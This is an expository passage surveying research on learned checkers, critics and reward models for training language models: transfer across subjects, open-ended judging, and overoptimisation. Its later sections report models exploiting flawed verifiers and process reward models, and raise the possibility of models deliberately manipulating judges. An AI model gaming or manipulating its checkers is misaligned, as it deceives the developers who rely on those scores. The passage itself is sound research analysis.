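In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained checkers to pick the better of two responses to one kind of instruction, then tested them on another kind, across 69 such changes. After training only on Python programming, LLaMA-30B picked the right response to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on history questions too would have given about 97%.

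An untrained rule does well on many of the same tasks. It picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one the language model rates as more probable per token. Correct answers to ordinary questions often resemble the model's training text. Across all the test tasks, the trained checkers matched this rule's choice 70% of the time and the correct verdict 66% of the time.

Some of the tasks were designed to expose checkers that had learned the wrong rule. In one, the instruction offered a reward such as $100 for disobeying it, and the checkers often preferred the disobedient response. On the 15 most challenging changes of task, Clymer and colleagues measured

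differential elicitation = (accuracy after source training − accuracy of the untrained rule) / accuracy after target training

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. The best method, which used the model's internal representations more directly, scored 12%. How well the perplexity rule worked on the training task barely predicted how often a checker later repeated the rule's mistakes, so the checkers may have relied on other features that familiar text tends to have, rather than on perplexity itself.

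Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested process reward models trained on mathematics on 2,059 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers combined them by weighted voting. The table shows the accuracy of a plain majority vote and the points that each checker added. The Qwen and Llama checkers were trained on the same human step labels for mathematics. VersaPRM was trained further on all 14 subjects.

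| Subject | Majority vote | Qwen, mathematics only | Llama, mathematics only | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +2.0 | +1.8 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
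| All except mathematics | 56.6% | +0.7 | +1.1 | +3.7 |

The checkers trained on mathematics helped most in subjects that involve calculation. Outside mathematics, the Llama checker's gain of 1.1 points amounts to about 21 of 1,909 questions. Differences within one subject are less reliable, because no subject has more than 150 questions and each question is worth about 0.7 points.

Weighted voting also makes weak checkers hard to detect. A checker that gives every solution the same score reproduces the majority vote exactly, so a gain near zero may mean its scores contain no useful information. When Zeng and colleagues used best-of-N, where the checker alone picks the answer, the checkers trained on mathematics did no better than majority voting, even in the group of subjects closest to mathematics.

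VersaPRM had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so its larger gains mostly show that a checker can learn to judge legal reasoning from examples of legal reasoning, not that the skill transfers between subjects. Producing those examples required an answer key for every subject, because a larger Llama model was given the correct answers when it labelled the steps of 84,098 solutions.

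People reviewed 90 solutions and agreed with 83% of the labels that marked a solution correct and 70% of those that reported an error. Without the answers and the detailed grading instructions, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. Zeng and colleagues removed both together, so the effect of removing each one alone is unknown.

Learning to solve problems might also make a model better at judging solutions. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 AIME problems without an answer key. An attempt earned 1 if its answer matched the model's most common answer to that problem and −1 otherwise. They adjusted the reward for matching attempts by up to 0.05 in either direction to favour solutions in which the model's uncertainty varied overall but changed smoothly. The target task was CriticBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct solutions from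 incorrect ones.

| Training | CriticBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Majority answer only | 66.8% |
| Majority answer and uncertainty pattern | 68.0% |
| Majority answer and random adjustment | 68.0% |

Adding the uncertainty pattern raised accuracy by 1.24 points over training on the majority answer alone, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 2.32. But random adjustments worked just as well. Even when all the attempts at a problem agree, any adjustment makes their rewards differ and so causes an update. In a repeat with different training problems, the random version had the highest CriticBench score.

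The gain over the untrained model was only a quarter of a point, and these results are not evidence that the chosen pattern taught the model to judge. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had likewise found that training a model to solve problems did not improve its judgement of proofs.

### Comparison with problem solvers

Solvers show a similar pattern across subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Ten models improved in their own domains and six improved outside them, where individual changes ranged from −28 to +24 points.

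The 18 models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same settings. Each copy trained on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, coding, or subjects that depend more on knowledge. None improved significantly on the other two domains combined. Training on mathematics helped with coding, but training on either mathematics or coding lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, which covered fields such as law, finance and medicine.

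The copy trained on knowledge problems improved at mathematics but got worse on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding problems share patterns of reasoning, while problems in law and medicine have little in common even with each other.

Not every model lost accuracy outside the training domain. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

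The checkers in the VersaPRM study also helped most in subjects close to mathematics and least in subjects such as history, but they did not cause the large losses seen in some solvers. Weighted voting limits the harm a poor checker can do, so this result does not show that judging transfers better than solving. A fair comparison would train a solver and a checker on the same problems and test both on the same new subject.

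### What goes with successful transfer

Some of the best evidence supports training on mixed data. Zeng and colleagues trained two checkers on equal numbers of examples, one on mathematics alone and the other on a random mixture of all 14 subjects. The checker trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics, as expected, since its training included the subjects in the test. It also did slightly better in mathematics, despite training on far fewer mathematics examples, so examples from other subjects seem to have helped there. In separate experiments with formal logic and proofs, Kamoi and colleagues found that mixed training data helped on tasks that neither source covered.

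Controlled comparisons also show that the starting model matters, although a model that is stronger at mathematics is not always a better start. Zeng and colleagues gave the Qwen and Llama mathematics checkers the same training on 14 subjects, and the Qwen version did worse. They attribute this to the limited general knowledge of its starting model, which specialised in mathematics. They also compared the Llama checker with an ordinary Llama model given the same training. The checker's earlier training on mathematics labels improved results in mathematics but made little difference in other subjects.

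Clymer and colleagues trained models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on the same tasks. Larger models transferred better to unrelated subjects, but on average they did no better on the tasks designed to expose a wrong rule.

The evidence on similarity of reasoning is less direct for checkers. Hu and colleagues' experiment with three copies was controlled, but it tested solvers, and the three sets of problems may also have differed in quality and difficulty. For checkers, the main evidence is that gains shrink from physics to history in the VersaPRM table, but those subjects also differ in other ways, including how often the generator's solutions were right to begin with.

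Some of the more successful checkers, including DeepSeek's and the o4-mini checker trained on flawed ProofWiki proofs, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the process reward models in the VersaPRM study give scores directly. But these checkers also differ in size, training data and subject, and none of the studies trained the same checker with and without written reasoning and then compared the two on a new subject. In DeepSeek's comparison, rewarding better explanations did not change the accuracy of the scores.

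## Open-ended tasks with no answer key

Essays, career advice and research reports have no answer key, so researchers can't test a checker on them the way they can test a mathematics checker on law or history exams. Developers still use learned checkers to train models on such work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has said that training its checker on checkable tasks improves its judgement of open-ended ones.

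### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot's claim concerns Kimi K2, a language model that judges its own answers to open-ended requests during training. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describes the process in three steps:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers teach the model to act as a critic, using public and in-house records of which responses people or models preferred.
2. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each open-ended request. The critic ranks them by comparing pairs of responses against written rubrics.
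3. Throughout reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic with the model's latest attempts at tasks that have verifiable rewards.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response. The criteria in K2's core rubrics are clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Other rubrics forbid habits such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's staff also write rubrics for specific kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own preferences unless the developers made it mandatory.

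Any transfer from checkable tasks would have to come from the third step. Kimi Team does not explain how it turns an attempt at a mathematics problem into a training example for the critic. One natural method would be to pair a correct attempt with an incorrect one and train the critic to prefer the correct one.

The verifiable rewards also vary in reliability. Some come from unit tests and answer keys, but a language model grades some of the instruction-following tasks, and a trained judge checks for factual claims that the context does not support. If the critic's updates include these model-graded tasks, it learns partly from other learned checkers.

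Kimi Team writes that the updates ground the critic's subjective judgements in verifiable data, so that progress on verifiable tasks improves its judgement on other tasks. The published results are for the finished model. K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses. The next best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 72.8%. K2 also ranked fifth on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two responses without knowing which models wrote them. On Moonshot's own Chinese benchmark, K2 won 60% to 65% of comparisons with three rival models and lost about 17%.

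People and model judges clearly like K2's answers, but we can't tell from these results what the critic's updates contributed, because K2 differs from its rivals in size, training data and almost every other part of its training. The updates could also help without transferring any skill. Kimi Team notes that the updates keep the critic's standards matched to a constantly changing model, and fresh examples of any kind might do the same.

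To isolate the effect of updating the critic on verifiable tasks, the developers could repeat the training twice, once with a critic that stays fixed after the first step and once with a critic updated on new preference data instead. They could then compare all three critics' verdicts with human judgments. The method section and main results of *Kimi K2* do not include such a comparison.

The same is true of *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), which extends learned judges to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished documents. It does measure a different kind of transfer, from images to text. After reinforcement learning on image tasks with checkable answers, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of academic subjects, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. But this is evidence about solving problems with answer keys, and the test did not involve the critic.

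Kimi Team also warns that K2's rubrics may favour confident answers to questions with no clear answer, because the rubrics reward directness and penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". A design reviewer trained this way could lose marks for its most useful comments, such as a warning that the design works only if a payment service responds within 60 seconds. Updates on mathematics problems might not correct the bias, since an answer key gives no credit for doubt either.

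### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

News reports in 2025, shortly before GPT-5's release, described a similar project at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises another news site's article, reports that OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier". This system automatically rated the quality of a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had also used it for the model that won gold at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

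OpenAI was less specific. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*, the company said it had optimised the olympiad model "very little" for the contest and had relied on general advances in reinforcement learning and computing power. This is consistent with OpenAI having used a general-purpose verifier but does not confirm that it did.

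Neither account describes the verifier's training data, states whether the verifier receives a reference answer, or gives a figure for how closely it agrees with people. The olympiad result is weak evidence about creative writing because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six problems from the same contest with a checker built for proofs.

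### Reasoning judges and human votes

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how training with known answers affects open-ended judgement. The researchers trained Llama models to choose the better of two responses, then measured how often the models agreed with answer keys and with human votes.

The training set has 22,000 pairs of responses. In 5,000 pairs, the request is a mathematics problem, and only one response reaches the correct answer. The other 17,000 pairs use real requests to a chatbot. A model slightly altered each request and answered the altered version. That answer served as the worse response. If a user asked for a weekend plan for Rome with small children, the worse response might be a good plan that ignores the children.

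The judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. It is rewarded only if it picks the better response in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response gets no reward.

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the target on 10,200 pairs voted on by Chatbot Arena users and 12,700 pairs from tests with answer keys. Guessing would score 50%. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that learned from the same pairs by a different method. The distilled models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning and had no specific training as judges.

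| Judge | Human votes | Answer keys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 8B, EvalPlanner | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 8B, J1 | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama 70B, EvalPlanner | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| Llama 70B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1% | 71.1% |
| Llama 70B, J1 | 66.3% | 72.9% |
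| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

J1 training improved the small model by about four points on both answer keys and human votes. The large model gained 7.2 points on answer keys but only 0.4 on votes, which is within sampling error. The other two training methods also gave the large model clear gains on answer keys and almost no change on votes.

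The two measures also rank judges differently. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, trained on 237,000 preference pairs, agreed with voters most often but scored 6.2 points below the large J1 model on questions with answer keys. GPT-4o was slightly better than J1 at predicting votes but 15 points worse at identifying correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 did well on both measures, so the two skills are compatible.

The way J1 judges may explain part of the gap. Whitehouse and colleagues found that the model learned to write its own reference answer and compare both responses with it. That helps when a question has one right answer, but a good poem may look nothing like the judge's own. The training pairs may also teach the wrong distinction, because they train the judge to notice when a response misses part of the request, while voters often choose between two responses that both address it.

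J1 did better on some other benchmarks. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, the large model improved from 85.4% to 93.3%, and it beat DeepSeek-R1 on the difficult chat and safety questions. However, Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose which version of the model to keep, so that result is probably somewhat inflated.

More than three-quarters of J1's training pairs came from ordinary chat, so it is an imperfect test of transfer from checkable work. A better test would train a judge on the 5,000 mathematics pairs alone and compare its judgements with human votes. The voters were also ordinary users who may not have noticed factual errors, so their votes can't replace expert judgement. The test of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of which had no code, used paid raters, but its design favoured the critic.

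### Rewarding a critic for the revision that follows

WebLoop's critic earned a reward when its review led to a better web page, as measured by a browser. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to creative writing and research reports, where no program can measure improvement. It uses a language model, gpt-oss-120B, to judge improvement instead.

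A writer model produces a draft, the critic comments on it, and the writer revises. The judge then reads the instruction, the draft, the critique and the revision. It gives separate scores for whether:

- the critique identifies a real weakness
- the writer followed the critique
- the part it addressed improved
- the critique and revision remain faithful to the instruction

Finally, the judge gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. For example, a critic might ask the author of a design document to explain what happens when the payment provider is down. If the author ignores the request and polishes the introduction instead, the critic should get a low score even though the document has improved.

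For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, and the same writer revises the draft separately using each one. The group formula for advantages then compares the four scores. Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both critic and writer. After training the critic, they also trained the writer to prefer revisions that the judge had rated better than the drafts. In the fullest version, they alternated between training the critic and the writer for three rounds.

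The table shows scores out of 100 on WritingBench and the percentage of reference key points that research reports covered on DeepResearch-Gym. The untrained writer's first drafts scored 72.3 on WritingBench and covered 71.9% of the key points on DeepResearch-Gym.

| Feedback on the draft | WritingBench, revised draft | WritingBench, trained writer | Key points, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
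| None | 73.3 | – | – |
| Critique of a different text | 72.9 | – | – |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 73.5% |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 74.4 | 75.6 | 74.4% |
| Critic rewarded for a good critique | 74.2 | 75.2 | 74.2% |
| Critic rewarded by the full method | 75.1 | 76.0 | 75.2% |
| Full method, alternating with the writer | – | 76.7 | 76.1% |

A second attempt without feedback produced about a third of the improvement in the revised drafts. Using a critique of a different text worked slightly worse than using no critique, so the rest of the improvement depended on what the critique recommended.

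After the writer was trained, the full reward had only a small advantage over rewarding just a better revision, at 0.33 points on WritingBench and 0.84 on key points. These differences are larger than the standard deviations Kim and colleagues report, but those come from repeated outputs by one trained model, so a second training run could give a different gap.

Three university students also compared responses to 50 WritingBench requests. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the full method in 42 cases and the untrained writer in 3. They also preferred the full method's writer to the one trained on gpt-oss-120B's critiques, by 35 to 7. They did not compare it with the writers trained on the two simpler rewards, so there is no human evidence that the extra parts of the reward help.

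Kim and colleagues tested whether the reward reflected preferences specific to one model by having Claude Opus 4.8 rescore four critiques for each of 200 requests. It picked the same best critique as the original model 89.5% of the time. Both models could still favor the same qualities, for instance longer or more elaborate prose.

Ratings of critiques on their own were a poor guide to their usefulness. In a separate test, the judge rated larger models' critiques more highly, but on average the resulting revisions were hardly better. Critics also worked best with the writer they had trained with. A critic trained with a different writer, Llama-3.2-3B, raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.6 for one trained with Qwen3-8B. A company whose engineers write its design documents would therefore want evidence that a critic helps people, not only a particular model.

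### Grading answers against a hidden source

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) reduce the judge's task by giving it a source document. They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection. A large model read each document and wrote questions about it, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria.

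The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, sees only the question. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, sees the question, the answer, the rubric and the source passage. It awards points for each criterion, and the reward is

reward = points awarded / points available

Suppose the task is to explain why a battery material degrades. The rubric gives 4 points for naming the mechanism, 3 for the temperature at which it starts and 3 for a caveat about the measurements. An answer that earns 4, 1.5 and 0 points on these gets a reward of 0.55. Partial credit lets training distinguish between answers that would all fail a single pass-or-fail test.

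Splitting the grade can also reduce random error. If the judge's errors on the criteria are independent and each criterion's score, as a share of its available points, has an error variance of τ², then the variance of the reward's error is

τ² × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

For weights of 4, 3 and 3, the variance is 0.34τ², about a third of the variance for a single score. Errors that the criteria share do not average out. If the judge misreads the passage, it may get every criterion wrong in the same direction.

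On new questions from the same collection, the average reward rose from 26.1% before training to 71.7%. A model trained to imitate answers drawn from the documents scored 41.8%. The same model supplied the training rewards and judged this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare its grades with people's. Some of the increase could therefore come from learning which answers this judge scores highly.

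They also tested the model on four benchmarks with answer keys:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

These scores are stronger evidence of learning because they do not depend on the judge. But the untrained model did no better than chance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, so part of the gain may come from learning to give an answer in the expected form. On GPQA Diamond, the model improved by 16 of 198 questions in a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues also did not report how the model trained by imitation did on these benchmarks, so the gain may come from training on scientific questions in general rather than from the rubrics.

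This is reference-based checking. The judge determines only whether the answer contains what the rubric's author found important in one document, so a good answer can lose marks if it relies on newer research or rightly disagrees with the document.

The company could still use the method to train its design reviewer. The reviewer would comment on an old design document, and a judge with a report of a later failure would grade whether the comments anticipated that failure. The company would have to leave out failures that nobody could have predicted from the document. Otherwise the reviewer would learn to list every common failure in case one of them had happened.

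### Agreement with fallible judges

In all these experiments, the target for open-ended work is someone's opinion or another model's output:

| Result | Source of the target score |
|---|---|
| K2's win rate in creative writing | A language model |
| K2's rank on Chatbot Arena | Votes by users |
| J1's agreement with human votes | Votes by users |
| WritingBench scores for revision-trained critics | An automatic evaluator |
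| Preferences on 50 writing requests | Three students |
| Rubric scores on new scientific questions | The model that supplied the training reward |

Agreement with such a source can be a misleading measure of accuracy. Suppose that a checker gives the right verdict with probability a and a panel of reviewers with probability b, and that their mistakes are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they agree with probability

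ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a panel giving pass-or-fail verdicts is right 80% of the time, a checker that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the panel's, agrees with it in only 77% of cases. A checker that makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel is right only 80% of the time but always agrees with it. Choosing between the two checkers by their agreement with the panel would therefore select the less accurate one.

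Shared mistakes are likely when a checker learns from human preferences, as K2's critic does at the start, or when the checker and the evaluator are both language models trained on similar text. The formula also makes J1's low agreement with voters hard to interpret. Even a perfect judge would disagree with some careless votes, so a score of 66% could reflect errors by the judge, the voters or both.

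Mathematicians can often settle disagreements about whether a proof is correct. When GPT-5 rejected proofs that experts had marked correct, Huang and colleagues examined the disputed steps and found that the model was often right. Someone can also check whether a paper cited in a research report supports a claim, although this may take hours. But there may be no correct answer to how much space the report should give each of two rival theories.

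On some questions, people disagree about the standard for a good answer. Moonshot's rubrics penalize disclaimers in a chatbot's answer, while a doctor might consider them essential in medical advice. A checker trained to one standard will make mistakes by the other, and training it on more mathematics problems will not settle which standard to use.

A design document raises some questions of fact, such as whether repeated payment attempts will charge customers twice, and others that depend on what the company values, such as whether a simpler system is worth a slower response. The factual questions have right answers even if nobody knows them yet. Practice on checkable tasks could plausibly help a reviewer with these, but an overall rating from a panel of engineers would combine both kinds and hide where the reviewer had improved.

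## What happens when systems are selected or trained against the checker

Suppose experts judge a sample of the company's design documents and find that the reviewer is right about 95% of them. That figure applies to documents like those in the sample. If the company then uses the reviewer's scores to choose among many AI-written designs, or to train the model that writes them, it will end up with the designs that score highest, and the reviewer's mistakes can be far more common among those.

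### One error in a hundred

Suppose 1% of candidate designs contain an error that the reviewer scores as perfect. If the candidates are independent, a batch of N includes at least one such design with probability

1 − 0.99ᴺ

which is about 4% for a batch of 4 and 98% for a batch of 400. The reviewer's accuracy on a random design is the same in both cases.

Whether the system picks the faulty design depends on the other designs' scores. If no sound design gets a perfect score, the system always picks the faulty one. If sound designs can also get perfect scores and the system breaks ties at random, the result depends on how common they are. When 20% of candidates are sound designs with perfect scores, the system picks a faulty design from a large batch about 5% of the time. When only 0.1% are, it does so 91% of the time. Searching through many candidates is therefore riskiest on hard tasks,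 where developers have the most reason to do it. With Cobbe and colleagues' checker, accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates.

Training can do more damage than selection, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. Suppose training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is a model that produces each output with a probability proportional to

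original probability × exp(w × score)

where w is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the faulty 1% of designs score 1 and all the others score 0.5, faulty designs make up 60% of the output at w = 10 and 99.6% at w = 20. Simple pass-or-fail rewards carry a similar risk. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours wrongly accepted responses even over correct ones that earn the same reward.

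### The overoptimisation laws

Overoptimisation means pushing a score so hard that true quality falls. Measuring it requires the true quality of a huge number of outputs, which is expensive if people have to judge them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label which response was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to act as checkers by predicting those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

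Gao and colleagues expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 candidates and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

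Larger proxies and more labelled data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making the language model larger barely changed the distance at which the peak occurred.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs that differ too much from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but not beyond a certain length. A reviewer trained on patches is outside its training data as soon as it reads a design document, even without any optimisation. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, and true quality would keep rising, only more slowly than the score.

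The experiment leaves out any difference between the gold judge and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a judge, which theirs could not.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods follow the same formula as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

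Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more labelled data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. Extra optimisation stops raising the bound once K passes 5.3 in the first case and 9.9 in the second. A hundred times as many labels therefore buys only a modest increase.

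Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, though log M itself fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They simulated training with the exponential formula above instead of retraining the language model.

A single gold score can't show which kinds of checker error do the most harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with a task in which a model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action. A program serves as an exact oracle by computing which facts determined the decision. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models against deliberately flawed verifiers while the oracle scored every output. The explanations' true quality was 0.731 before this training.

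| Verifier used in training | Average gap from exact score | Chance of preferring the worse explanation | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.871 |
| Cannot tell some related facts apart | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.825 |
| Overlooks one kind of error, version A | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Overlooks one kind of error, version B | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.629 | 0.504 | 0.714 |

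The verifier that ignored the reasons had by far the largest average gap, but it did less harm than either version that overlooked an error. It soon gave every output full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Version B did more harm because it rewarded explanations that got worse in a way it could not detect. By the end, the scores it gave averaged 0.940. Version B did some damage in all ten replication runs, and the damage was clear in seven, but the amount varied and the task is narrow.

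An accurate average can still hide an increase in one kind of failure. In a robotics experiment, *CriticHack* (2026) found that optimisation raised the task success rate while one specific failure became more common. The company's designs could likewise improve overall while more of them lose data in a crash.

### The same recipe on two tasks

A verifier can also be a good training signal for one task and a harmful one for another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, had models write four answers to each question about an image. A verifier scored the answers without seeing the correct one, and training raised the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest. The table shows accuracy before and after training for one model trained with one verifier. MathVista contains mathematics questions, and MMMU college-level questions in 30 subjects.

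| Benchmark | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 65.4% → 75.0% | 65.0% → 73.0% |
| MMMU | 49.5% → 53.3% | 51.4% → 50.6% |

A developer who looked only at the training questions would have seen an improvement both times. The 0.8-point loss on MMMU is small for a test of 200 questions, but over six pairings, accuracy rose by an average of 3.52 points on the training questions and fell by an average of 1.42 points on the held-out ones.

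Lin used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro as verifiers without training them further. The experiment shows that a verifier's usefulness may not carry over to a new task, but it does not test whether training the verifier against an oracle affects whether it does.

To separate the causes, Lin compared the directions in which different preferences would change the model. The first angle is between the update from the verifier's preferences and the update from correct preferences on the same questions. The second is between the correct update for the training questions and the correct update for the held-out ones. If the two angles total less than 90°, a small step in the verifier's direction must help on the held-out questions. On MathVista the angles were about 41° and 39°. In one MMMU pairing they were about 68° and 72°, and the verifier's update pointed slightly away from the correct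 update for the held-out questions.

Lin's remedy is to train on a pair of answers only if the verifier scores the preferred answer at 0.9 or higher. For the pairing in the table, this raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 41% to 64%. Across all six pairings, the mean held-out effect changed from −1.42 to +0.98 points, and five of the six models ended above their starting accuracy.

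Training on correct preferences for all the pairs gained only 0.80 points, so training on some MMMU questions evidently does little to improve answers to others, however accurate the verdicts are. The filter also keeps any wrong answer that the verifier scores as perfect, so it would not remove the faulty 1% in the selection example.

### Critics that fall behind

As a system improves, it makes different mistakes, so a critic suited to its early attempts may be of little use later. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained agents in four simulated environments. A critic read each attempt and its score, then wrote a diagnosis, and the agent tried again. The common causes of failure changed during training. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B.

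| Task | No critic | Fixed critic | Critic updated with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Searching for answers | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Keeping the critic fixed lowered performance by an average of 8.3 points here and 6.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of this loss may occur because a fixed critic gets less training than an updated one. The shopping task gives better evidence that a fixed critic falls behind the agent, since the agent with the fixed critic did well early on but was later overtaken.

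Li and colleagues also adjusted the critic's reward to keep it useful as the agent improved. The critic earns

log((1.1 − score before) / (1.1 − score after))

which is 0.29 if its advice raises a score from 0.90 to 0.95, but only 0.05 for a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. A critic rewarded for the plain difference in score has less reason to look for the small faults in nearly perfect work.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, report a similar result for written rubrics. They repeatedly revised the software around a model, such as its instructions, tools and memory, without changing the model's weights. Average performance on unseen tasks was 53.7% when they updated the rubric that guided the revisions, 45.8% with no rubric and 44.4% with a fixed one. The fixed rubric did better than no rubric in three of the five fields, but much worse in knowledge work and code.

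### Remedies that need an oracle

A developer can refresh the checker by labelling the system's latest outputs and training on them. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the gold score rises by an extra

βd log k

Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from ten to twenty. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same at every stage, and did not test it.

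Refreshing a checker this way requires trusted verdicts on new work. Li and colleagues update their critic with rewards from the environment, and Chen and colleagues revise their rubric using task outcomes. *CAFE* (2026) trains a critic for search agents to prefer feedback that came before a success over feedback from a similar failed attempt. A company can do the same for patches, but a design's outcome may take years to appear.

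Developers can also mix tasks that have answer keys into the training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using rewards from a process reward model trained on human step labels. In every run that relied on this checker alone, the model ended up exploiting it. In one, real accuracy dropped sharply after 270 steps while the checker's scores rose. When Cheng and colleagues added answer keys for a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable.

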